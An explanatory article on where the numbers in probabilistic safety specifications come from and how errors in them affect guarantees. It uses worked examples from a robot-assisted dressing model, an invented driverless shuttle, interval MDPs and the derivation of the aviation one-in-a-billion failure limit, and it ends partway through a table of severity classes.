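# Where the Numbers in Probabilistic Safety Specifications Come From, and How Wrong They Can Be

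## What a probabilistic safety specification says and which numbers it needs

A probabilistic safety specification requires the probability or rate of a harmful event to stay below a stated limit. Engineers write these specifications for things that nobody can make perfectly safe, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, driverless cars and robots that touch people, and some researchers would like to write them for advanced AI. For a robot that helps people get dressed, a specification might require that fewer than one attempt in ten end with the robot giving up. A requirement that the robot never fail would be useless, because no real robot meets it. An engineer can check whether the robot meets the one-in-ten limit by building a mathematical model of it and calculating how often it gives up.

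The calculation needs numbers for how often a sleeve snags, how often the robot detects the snag, and how much worse one failure is than another. Some of these numbers are measured, some come from experts or an industry-wide standard, and some have no identifiable source.

### One rule, symbol by symbol

The dressing rule is real. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe a robot arm that helps a person into a jacket. The sleeve can snag on its way up the arm, and then the robot asks the person for help, tries to free the sleeve itself, or aborts. The rule about aborting reads:

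P<0.1 [ F s = 8 ]

- *P* is the probability of whatever stands in the square brackets.
- *<0.1* is the limit: the probability has to stay below 10%. (In one place the paper has "no greater than 10%", which makes no practical difference.)
- *F* means "eventually", at some point in the run.
- *s = 8* picks out one state of the model. The model has ten numbered states, and number 8 is "task aborted".

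The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about systems that behave partly at random. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) calls the two layers of a PCTL formula path formulas and state formulas. The path formula, in brackets, describes a single run, and each run either fits the description or doesn't. The state formula adds the *P* in front, which sets a limit on the probability that a run fits. The dressing rule is therefore equivalent to requiring that the probability of never reaching state 8 be above 90%.

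"Eventually" causes no problem here because a dressing comes to an end. For a machine that runs indefinitely, *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) points out that the probability of eventually meeting a hazard is 1 if the hazard can happen at all and 0 if it can't. The paper therefore uses a time limit, "within *k* steps". A percentage also means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. If the robot dresses the same person every morning and has exactly a 10% chance of aborting each time, that person has about a 52% chance of at least one abort in a week, assuming the mornings are independent.

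Counting an abort as harm is also slightly odd, because aborting is the robot's safe way out of trouble. The model sends every undetected snag to the abort state too, so the rule covers undetected snags as well as aborts. Otherwise, a robot that never aborted and kept pulling would seem to pass.

### What a model checker computes

A model checker is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula, or the probability that it does. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached the current state.

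*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The probabilities come from the die, and the actions come from the players, who choose which fruit to pick when the die lands on one particular face. The full game has around 22,500 states, and the paper's model checker, Storm, finds that the best possible play wins with probability 0.63. A safety analysis usually focuses on the worst case, which is the highest probability of harm that any way of choosing actions could produce.

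The dressing model contains no choices. Even whether the robot asks for help is a matter of probability in it. That makes it a Markov chain, which is an MDP with one action per state, and it is small enough to check by hand. Take the example values that Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues use for their charts, with a dressing that lasts two time steps:

1. In the first step the robot detects a possible snag with probability 0.9. Otherwise (0.1) the jacket goes on.
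2. After a possible snag, the jacket still goes on with probability 0.1. With probability 0.2 the snag worsens undetected and the robot aborts. With probability 0.7 the robot starts to deal with it.
3. In dealing with it, the robot aborts at once with probability 0.3. Otherwise it tries a remedy. Suppose, generously, that every remedy works. The dressing then starts again from the beginning.

Out of 100 dressings, on average, 19 finish on the first pass, 18 abort after an undetected snag, and 63 reach the third stage. Of those 63, 18.9 abort and 44.1 start again. If *x* is the probability of an abort, then *x* = 0.18 + 0.189 + 0.441*x*, which gives *x* = 0.369 / 0.559, or about 0.66. A model checker solves an equation like this for each state.

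So at these values the robot aborts two dressings in three, against a limit of one in ten. The paper uses the values to draw charts of other properties and reports no measurements behind them, so this result is not evidence of how well the robot performs. The arithmetic is correct, but it would also be correct for values that made the robot look excellent.

### Which numbers can be false

The 10% in the rule is a threshold, the largest probability or rate of harm that the specification allows. The 0.9 for detecting a snag is a model probability, one assumed in the model of the system and its surroundings. The dressing paper also assigns penalties of 10 for an undetected escalation and 5 for an abort. These are hazard weights, which set how much one bad outcome counts relative to another, or to delay and cost.

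Only the model probabilities are straightforwardly true or false. Enough trials would settle whether this robot detects about 90% of snags on these people in these jackets. A threshold, such as the 10% limit, is somebody's choice about how much risk to accept, so no trial could show that it is wrong. One can still object that the choice is reckless, or that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Hazard weights are choices too, but an engineer who says that they represent what patients prefer is making a factual claim about patients, which can be false.

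Weights can also make a probability threshold hard to see. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues limit the expected cost of undetected escalation (its weight times its probability), and one of their charts marks costs of 0.3 and above as an alert zone. With a weight of 10, a cost of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 3%. Another of their charts draws the "safety threshold" for the same event at 50%. Neither line is a miscalculation, but a robot with a 20% chance of undetected escalation is in the alert zone on the first chart and safe on the second.

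### Where the numbers come from

Data is the most respectable source for these numbers. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) bases the dressing robot's force limits on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the arms of seven healthy volunteers while a sensor recorded the force. The volunteers held the stiff postures common after a stroke. Forces up to 15 newtons count as normal, and forces above 35 newtons count as hazardous. Any count of snags depends on these limits, which are based on what healthy people found comfortable. The researchers expect to adjust them for elderly and post-stroke users.

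Where records are missing, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions a study of a pharmacy that converted expert estimates of working conditions and mental demands into rates of human error. Tests of expert panels can measure how well experts make such estimates. However, *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) argues that experts often know how a whole system performs but struggle to put a probability on a single transition between its states. Somebody who has watched a fruit-picking robot for 200 missions can say that it succeeds about 80% of the time, but would find it much harder to estimate the chance that it moves from "picking" to "failed to pick".

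Other numbers come from convention. Many technical standards use safety integrity levels, which, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. An engineer who adopts one of these levels can use its figure without having to justify it again.

Finally, a number can be a guess. Güdemann and Ortmeier analysed a small control system with two sensors, a main computing unit, a backup unit and a monitor that switches between them. They assumed a failure rate of 10⁻² per hour for most faults, and a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the backup fails to start when called. From these two round powers of ten, they calculated a seven-digit probability of losing all output within an hour, 2.964375 × 10⁻¹⁷. The model also lets failed parts recover at random. If they stayed failed, the probability of both computing units being down within the hour would be about 10⁻²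 × 10⁻², or one in ten thousand, which is more than a trillion times the calculated probability of losing all output. The example is harmless as a demonstration of a method, but its result would look like a measurement if someone quoted it without the assumptions.

Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues trace their requirements for the dressing robot, one of which uses the 10% figure, to an earlier hazard analysis, *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021). It identified 41 hazards from user errors and 105 from robot errors, and graded severity in words, from "no hazard" and "user annoyance" up to "high". Its main text sets no limit on any probability. The analysis explains why snags matter, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 20%. The figure may well have been chosen only because it is a round number.

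In practice the origins mix. A common method starts from a prior guess *p*₀, treats it as if it were worth *n*₀ observations, and updates it as real observations arrive:

estimate = (*n*₀ × *p*₀ + number of successes) / (*n*₀ + number of trials)

Suppose the prior guess is 0.8 and counts as 200 observations, and the robot then succeeds in only 30 of 50 new trials. The estimate falls to 190/250, or 0.76, although the new success rate is 0.6. If the guess had counted as 10 observations, the estimate would be about 0.63. The slow response is sensible if the 0.8 comes from 200 past trials. But if the 200 only reflects how confident an expert felt, the guess still outweighs the new evidence until many more trials have been run. The dressing robot uses a version of this method that gives recent observations more weight.

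### Building a probability from parts

Many of the events that matter most are too rare to have a useful record, so engineers break them into parts that do have one. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), estimates how often accidents happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. Its two standard diagrams are the event tree and the fault tree.

An event tree, as defined in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Event tree*, starts with an initiating event and moves forward in time, branching according to whether each safety system works, until every branch ends in recovery or damage. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. Analysts continue until they reach what the NRC's *Fault tree* calls "a point where data are available" for the part.

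A fire-protection system from Lunt's presentation on fault trees shows how event trees and fault trees fit together. Suppose the initiating event is a fire that occurs once in 20 years. The event tree has one branch where the system responds and one where it fails to respond. The fault tree explains the failure branch. The system fails if detection fails OR the water deluge fails. Detection fails if the heat detector fails AND the smoke detector fails. The deluge fails if the pump doesn't start OR the nozzles are blocked.

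Using invented numbers, we assume that each detector has a 10% chance of failing, the pump 2% and the nozzles 1%. If the failures are independent, AND means multiplying their probabilities, so detection fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. OR means multiplying the probabilities that each part works and subtracting the result from 1. The deluge therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.03, and the whole system fails with probability about 0.04. Multiplying one fire in 20 years by 0.04 gives roughly one uncontrolled fire in 500 years.

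The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose both detectors share one power supply and fail only when it fails. Then detection fails 10% of the time instead of 1%, the whole system fails about 13% of the time, and an uncontrolled fire occurs roughly once in 160 years. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. The fire rate calculated by assuming independence was too low by a factor of three, even though the numbers for the individual parts were all correct.

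### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability can express two different things. A fair die shows each face with probability 1/6, and no amount of study will reveal the next throw. That is chance variation. But perhaps nobody has checked that the die is fair. That is lack of knowledge, and throwing the die a few thousand times would reduce it. (The technical terms are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.)

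Volk and colleagues include both kinds of uncertainty in the orchard game. With a fair die, the best play wins with probability 0.63. When they express a small doubt about the die by letting each face have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the winning probability could lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80. The figure 0.63 accounts for the luck of the throws but not for doubt about the die.

These intervals account only for uncertainties that somebody has thought of. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* attributes the uncertainty in risk estimates to chance, imperfect information, and the fact that reality is more complex than any computer model. If an analyst left the shared power supply out of the tree, the omission would be an example of the third source, and the analyst would have no number to put an interval around.

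When a model checker reports that a specification holds, it gives a guarantee, which is a proved or calculated statement that the specification holds if the model is right. The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the model's numbers, so it is equally valid whether a detection rate was measured in 10,000 trials or entered as a placeholder to get the program running. Whether to trust a guarantee therefore depends on who produced its numbers, how wrong they have been or could be, and how much of the guarantee would still hold with an error of that size.

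## How much a proved bound moves when an input is wrong

An error in an input can barely affect a guarantee or make it worthless, depending on the size of the error and how much the result changes when that input changes (the result's sensitivity). A small invented example shows both.

Suppose a driverless shuttle drives over a pedestrian crossing 1,000 times in the period its specification covers. Each time, it fails to detect a pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴. A backup brake then has to act, and it fails with probability 10⁻³. A crash requires both failures, so if they are independent, the crash probability is 10⁻⁷ each time and about 10⁻⁴ over the whole period. The specification allows 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the calculated probability, so the shuttle passes.

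### Wrong rates and a shared fault

If both inputs are three times too low, the true crash probability is nine times higher, about 9 × 10⁻⁴, well over the limit. Even competent analysts can make a threefold error in an input. Güdemann and Ortmeier distinguish failures per demand, such as a brake that doesn't respond when called, from failures per unit of time. A brake that breaks silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour will be broken 0.1% of the time, on average, if mechanics inspect it every 200 hours, and 0.3% of the time if they inspect it every 600 hours.

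Now suppose that both rates are right, but 5% of misses come from a fault, such as a drop in voltage, that also disables the brake. After a miss, the brake then fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. The crash probability over 1,000 crossings rises to about 5 × 10⁻³, or 25 times the limit. This common-cause failure raises the crash probability more than tripling both inputs does, and testing the brake on a healthy shuttle would never reveal it.

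Even a much rarer shared fault, one that disables the brake in one miss out of 1,000, would double the chance of a crash and use up the spare factor of two. To be 95% confident that the brake fails in fewer than one in 1,000 misses, an engineer would have to observe about 3,000 misses with no brake failure. At one miss per 10,000 crossings, that takes about 30 million crossings. Engineers can stage misses instead, but then they test only the faults they have thought of.

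### Errors that compound

In the shuttle example, a 1% error in either rate changes the result by about 1%. Other models are far more sensitive. In one, a machine starts with a safety margin of ten units. At each step the margin shrinks by one unit with probability *p* and otherwise grows by one, and harm occurs if the margin ever reaches zero.

Let *r* be the probability of ever losing one unit. Either the next step takes it, or the margin grows and the machine then has to lose two units:

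*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*²

The solution is *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*) when *p* is below 0.5, and *r* = 1 otherwise. The probability of losing all ten units is *r*¹⁰, which is 0.017 when *p* is 0.40, 0.134 when *p* is 0.45, and 1 when *p* is 0.50. An engineer who estimates *p* as 0.40 when it is really 0.45 underestimates the risk by a factor of almost eight. If *p* is really 0.50, the same estimate gives a failure probability of 0.017 for a machine that is certain to fail eventually. Reliably distinguishing 0.40 from 0.45 takes several hundred observed steps.

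### A bound that holds for any model

There is a general limit on how much damage an error can do in a fixed number of steps. Suppose that in every state, the true probability of any set of next states differs from the modelled one by at most ε. (The condition covers sets because many tiny errors on single states can add up.) Now run the true system and the model side by side. Their probabilities overlap except for a share of at most ε, so one can pair their random draws in such a way that both take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε. They stay together for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An event that depends only on those *n* steps can turn out differently only if the two have parted. Therefore:

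|true probability − modelled probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ *n*ε

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general version and shows that the middle expression is tight, meaning that it can't be improved without knowing more about the model. The shared fault in the shuttle nearly reaches this bound. The fault adds about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the crash probability of each crossing. The bound for 1,000 crossings is 5 × 10⁻³, and the crash probability rises by about that much.

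For the tripled rates, the bound is nearly useless. Tripling the rates shifts about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of probability per crossing, so *n*ε is 0.2, but the crash probability rises by only 8 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of the shift goes into misses that the brake catches, but the bound also covers the case where all of it goes into crashes. To prove from *n*ε alone that the shuttle stays within its limit, an engineer would need ε to be at most 10⁻⁷, which is as small as the crash probability per crossing. The bound is weak for rare events because it limits the absolute change in probability, which can look negligible and still be many times the probability of the event.

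Bian and Abate also derive a limit on how well an observer could tell two such models apart. The shuttle with tripled rates is nine times as likely to crash as the modelled one, but someone who watches 1,000 crossings by one of the two can guess which it is correctly at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* that the standard statistical inequality doesn't help to bound the relative change in a small probability *P*, because the bound it gives grows like 1/√*P*. At *P* = 10⁻⁴ that is a factor of 100, although the true relative sensitivity is usually far smaller. They call the inequality "rather useless" here. Their replacement applies simultaneously to every event whose probability is at or above a chosen minimum. It is less accurate than a direct calculation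 for one event, but it can identify inputs that an engineer may safely estimate only roughly.

### Wrong hazard weights

Hazard weights affect a guarantee indirectly, through the system's decisions. Suppose the shuttle's designers count one crash as 1,000 unnecessary brakings, and braking removes the risk of a crash. The shuttle should then brake whenever that risk exceeds 1/1,000, or 0.001. If a crash should have counted as 10,000 brakings, the shuttle should brake whenever the risk exceeds 0.0001.

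The error changes nothing when the risk is below 0.0001 or above 0.001, since both weights lead to the same decision. Between these thresholds, the shuttle drives on when it should brake. At the top of that range, driving on has an expected loss of 10,000 × 0.001, or ten brakings, compared with one for braking, so each wrong decision adds a loss of at most nine brakings. In the opposite case, where 1,000 is right and the designers use 10,000, the shuttle brakes too often, but each wrong decision adds a loss of at most 0.9 brakings.

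Nine brakings sounds tolerable, which is a fair argument for not agonising over the exact weight. But that total doesn't measure the probability of a crash, which is what the specification limits. If 20 of the 1,000 crossings fall in the band, with an average risk of 0.0005, driving on through all of them adds about 0.01 to the crash probability, which is 50 times the limit. A designer who relies on weights therefore still has to check the threshold separately. Because only the product of risk and weight matters, a risk estimate that is ten times too low causes the same wrong decisions as a weight that is ten times too low. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems face both kinds of error.

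### Leaving inputs as letters

An engineer who doubts an input can change it and run the model checker again, but that becomes tedious with many inputs. Parametric model checking leaves the doubtful inputs as letters and computes the result as a formula. For the dressing robot in the previous section, let *d* be the probability that the robot detects a possible snag in the first step (0.9 in the example) and *a* the probability that it aborts at once when dealing with a snag (0.3). The probability *x* of an abort is then:

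*x* = *d*(0.2 + 0.7*a*) / (1 − 0.7*d*(1 − *a*))

With the example values this gives 0.66, as before. Setting *a* to zero still gives 0.49, so making the robot less quick to give up would not be enough to meet the 10% limit. With *a* left at 0.3, *d* would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.22 to meet it. This calculation shows which numbers would have to change and by how much, which is more useful than a verdict that the robot fails. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention that studying slight variations in component reliability exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of a fault-tolerant circuit design.

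*Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) notes that the formulas can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even in models without loops. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) says that tools that work with such formulas rarely handle more than dozens of parameters.

Larger models need a faster calculation, which finds only the slope, the rate at which the result changes as each input moves slightly from its current value. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute slopes in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters, and can pick out the few inputs with the steepest slopes. Those inputs are natural candidates for more measurement.

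Gall and colleagues estimate slopes by simulation. For each run, they add up how strongly each parameter affected the log probability of the steps taken, multiply the sum by the value of the outcome, and average over runs. With 100,000 runs, the estimates were about 5% off on average in one set of tests. An exact solver took more than 200 seconds on models with about 260,000 states, and its running time rose steeply with model size, while the time simulation takes depends mainly on the length of a run. Simulation would work poorly for the shuttle because, with a crash probability of 10⁻⁴, 100,000 runs would contain about ten crashes, and only those would contribute to the estimate.

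A slope is also reliable only for small errors. With the ten-unit margin, the risk at *p* = 0.40 is 0.017. Extrapolating from the slope at that point gives a risk of about 0.05 at *p* = 0.45 and 0.09 at *p* = 0.50, but the true values are 0.134 and 1.

### Planning for the worst case in an interval

If an engineer can't say that a probability is 0.001 but can say that it lies between 0.0003 and 0.003, the model can use the interval directly. An interval MDP is an MDP with a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. The analysis assumes that an opponent, called "nature" in the literature, picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. A guarantee proved under this assumption holds for every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

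The standard way to compute it is robust value iteration. Let *V*(*s*) be the worst-case probability of eventual harm from state *s* when the controller chooses its actions as well as possible. Then:

*V*(*s*) = minₐ max_μ Σ μ(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)

Here *a* is an action available in *s*, μ is any assignment of probabilities to the next states *s*′ that stays within the intervals and adds up to 1, and the sum runs over all the next states. *V* is 1 in harmful states and starts at 0 everywhere else. The computer applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the equation for reaching a goal instead of avoiding harm, with "max" and "min" swapped.

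Finding the worst μ is easy. The procedure in Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, amounts to sorting the next states from worst to best, giving each its lower limit, and handing out the remaining probability from the worst state onward. Suppose an action can lead to a crash (*V* = 1, interval 0.01 to 0.03), a near miss (*V* = 0.1, interval 0.05 to 0.20) or a clear road (*V* = 0, interval 0.70 to 0.95). The lower limits add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to hand out:

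1. The crash takes 0.02 and reaches its upper limit of 0.03.
2. The near miss takes 0.15 and reaches 0.20.
3. The clear road gets the remaining 0.07, for a total of 0.77.

The worst-case risk is 0.03 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.05. The most favourable choice gives 0.015.

### What the worst case costs

The main drawback of plain intervals is excessive caution. They allow the worst value in each state separately, even where the real values can't all be bad together or have to be the same. One benchmark from Schnitzer and colleagues is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position in a known way, and on the reliabilities of the two channels, which are unknown but the same everywhere. Plain intervals allow a channel to be reliable in one place and unreliable in another.

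After 100,000 simulated runs, and at 99.9% confidence, plain intervals put the rover's probability of meeting its specification between 0 and 0.797. Requiring a single pair of channel reliabilities to fit all of the same data narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515. Computing time rose only from 92 to 115 seconds.

An aircraft benchmark with about 294,000 states shows a smaller gain at a higher price:

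| Method | Range for the probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.628 to 0.920 | 688 s |
| Shared parameters, approximate | 0.754 to 0.850 | 883 s |
| Shared parameters, tightest version tested | 0.769 to 0.838 | 4,464 s |

If a specification required a probability of at least 0.7, plain intervals couldn't prove that it was met, but either of the other methods could. A failed robust check may therefore mean only that the analysis was too pessimistic. The same happens with neural networks. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a digit-recognising network withstands small disturbances on 74.6% of images, where earlier methods could prove it for only 60.2%.

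The tightest method in the table didn't finish within two hours on the rover, and there is a theoretical reason to expect long running times. The survey by Suilen and colleagues reports that computing the worst case takes polynomial time if the uncertainties in different states are independent and form convex sets, as intervals do. If the uncertainties depend on each other, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all large models. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites proofs that checking PCTL formulas on interval MDPs takes polynomial time, but that finding robust strategies for several objectives at once is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still.

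Intervals that include zero cause a subtler problem. Suppose the shuttle must keep returning to its charger, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. With endless attempts, it will certainly get there. But if the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, the probability could be 0 every time, and the shuttle would never charge. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an interval allows a transition to be either present or absent, checking such long-run requirements becomes a game against nature, which picks the probabilities, and the standard shortcut for ordinary MDPs no longer works. Even without zeros, listing nature's options is impractical. By the paper's formula, a single action with 21 possible next states can have about 3.9 million extreme choices of probabilities, so its algorithms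 avoid listing them all.

### Somebody still has to supply the interval

If there are trials to count, statistics can supply the interval. Suppose the shuttle's backup brake fails once in 1,000 tests. That matches the assumed rate of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.0056. At that rate, the crash probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, almost three times the limit. It would take about 8,000 tests with the same failure rate to bring the upper end below 0.002, the highest rate at which the shuttle passes if the miss rate is exactly right. For an action that nobody has tried, Schnitzer and colleagues have to use the interval from 0 to 1.

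Without trials, someone has to choose the interval by judgement, and a narrow interval can be as unfounded as a single number. A Bayesian analysis instead assigns a prior probability to each possible model, but someone has to supply those probabilities too.

Even a well-measured interval can describe the wrong quantity. If the engineers tested the brake on healthy shuttles, their interval describes how often it fails on those shuttles, but the model's input should be how often it fails just after a miss. With the shared fault, that figure is 0.051, far outside the interval. Intervals also can't make up for a cause that the model omits, such as the voltage drop.

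Data can sometimes expose such a mistake. Schnitzer and colleagues look for parameter values that fit all their intervals at once, and if they find none, that is evidence that the model's structure is wrong. If the brake failed in 0.1% of track tests but after 5% of recorded misses, and there were enough of both, no single failure rate would fit. But the shuttle would record only about ten misses in 100,000 crossings, and even with a 5% failure rate, the chance that the brake worked after all ten is about 60%.

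## Aircraft certification: the one-in-a-billion limit

The threshold for passenger jets is real, unlike the invented one for the shuttle in the previous section. A failure that would cause multiple deaths should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation rules requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", but it doesn't contain the one-in-a-billion figure. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a number on "extremely improbable" in its 2024 advisory circular *System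 Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B). Manufacturers may follow the circular or propose another method. An appendix to the circular explains where the number came from.

### Three inputs from the Concorde era

British regulators derived the limit from their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s:

1. They took the probability of a severe accident from any cause to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
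2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, contains the same derivation and describes the figure of 100 as chosen "arbitrarily". The limit applies to each condition so that engineers can check one system at a time. To check an aircraft against a total of 10⁻⁷, they would have to analyse all its systems and add up the results, which the British regulators found too onerous. Using 10⁻⁶ to set a limit is also a choice. The European guidance justifies it only on the grounds that it "seems reasonable" not to let new designs do worse than the existing accident rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness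 compares that rate with a human lifetime. A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million hours is roughly one per long lifetime.

Other inputs would have produced other limits:

| Severe accidents per hour | Share due to systems | Catastrophic conditions | Limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 500 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30% | 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
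| 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

In practice the limit stays at 10⁻⁹ even if the assumed number of conditions is wrong, so the error changes the total rate. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one accident per two million hours, which is five times the 10⁻⁷ that the regulators meant to allow. The FAA also accepts results up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are rarely precise. The 500 conditions could then total 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than the rate for accidents of all kinds that the derivation started from. This is a worst case, since many conditions will be well below the limit.

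The number also fits its definition better for small fleets than for large ones. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. If 100 aircraft fly 100,000 hours each, a condition at the limit has a 1% chance of ever occurring, which fits the definition. If 5,000 aircraft fly 60,000 hours each, the chance is about 26%.

### What may not be settled by calculation

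The FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval if experience shows that the failure can happen. The values apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". Most importantly, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and must ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a design in which one broken bolt would be catastrophic by calculating that the bolt breaks once in a trillion hours.

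A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude they won't happen. The FAA forbids using probabilities to make that case. The system does not cover some equipment. Emergency exits and their lighting, for example, have their own design requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to assign them a probability.

The FAA also assigns no probability to errors by crews or mechanics, because it doesn't consider it feasible to quantify them. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis assumes that they succeed, which treats the chance of pilot error as zero. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

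### Multiplying small numbers

Many failures are dangerous only in particular conditions, so analysts multiply the failure rate by the probability of the condition. Appendix E of the circular lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For several conditions it gives two values, one from in-service observation or earlier guidance and one from studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre:

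| Condition | Observation or earlier guidance, per flight | Netherlands studies, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Situation that requires a stall warning | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stall | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Speed above the operating maximum | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The table lists two values for the probability of needing a stall warning, which differ by a factor of 2,500, without indicating which to use. Suppose that a missing warning in that situation would be catastrophic, and that a flight lasts one hour. The warning system could then be out of action on one flight in ten million using the higher value, or one in 4,000 using the lower.

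Cargo fires show why the 10⁻⁹ limit is not enough on its own. In the table, the rate of cargo fires is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If an unsuppressed fire is catastrophic, a suppression system that failed one time in 35 would still meet the limit. The FAA therefore adds a separate requirement for such a system when it has no backup. Any single failure that disables it must meet the limit for a less severe class of failure, about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

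Multiplying failure probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. Ice on the sensors, for instance, could mislead a crew into flying too slowly and disable the stall warning at the same time. The FAA acknowledges that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for checks on equipment installed close together, on outside events such as fires and burst tyres, and on shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. If the manufacturer can't show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one failure. Since one failure must never be catastrophic, the manufacturer has to separate the systems rather than just estimate how often they fail together.

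Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that building two versions of a component separately clearly improves reliability, but that it is very difficult to quantify by how much. Their paper draws on their experience in assuring aircraft and other critical systems.

### Failures that nobody notices

A backup can fail silently and stay broken for many flights, so the risk grows with the time between inspections, as it does for the brake in the previous section.

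FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that accompanied the circular, sets extra limits for pairs of failures that are catastrophic together if one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1/1,000, and the rate of the other failure must be around 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. If both were at their maximum, their product would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the overall limit, so at least one has to be lower.

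MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that nobody can apply the circular's new formula for averaging hidden failures as written. The complaint appears to be right. According to the text, the analyst should add up the probabilities for all flights and divide by the number of flights, but the formula divides the probability for only one unspecified flight. Suppose a part has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing on each flight and mechanics check it every 1,000 flights. On an average flight, the probability that it is broken is about 0.005. Even if the analyst uses the last flight before the check, when the probability is highest, the formula gives about 0.00001, which is 500 times too low. Manufacturers can propose to keep using the older formula, which the European guidance retains.

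### Severity classes and the 737 MAX

Every limit depends on how severe the manufacturer judges the failure to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
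| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

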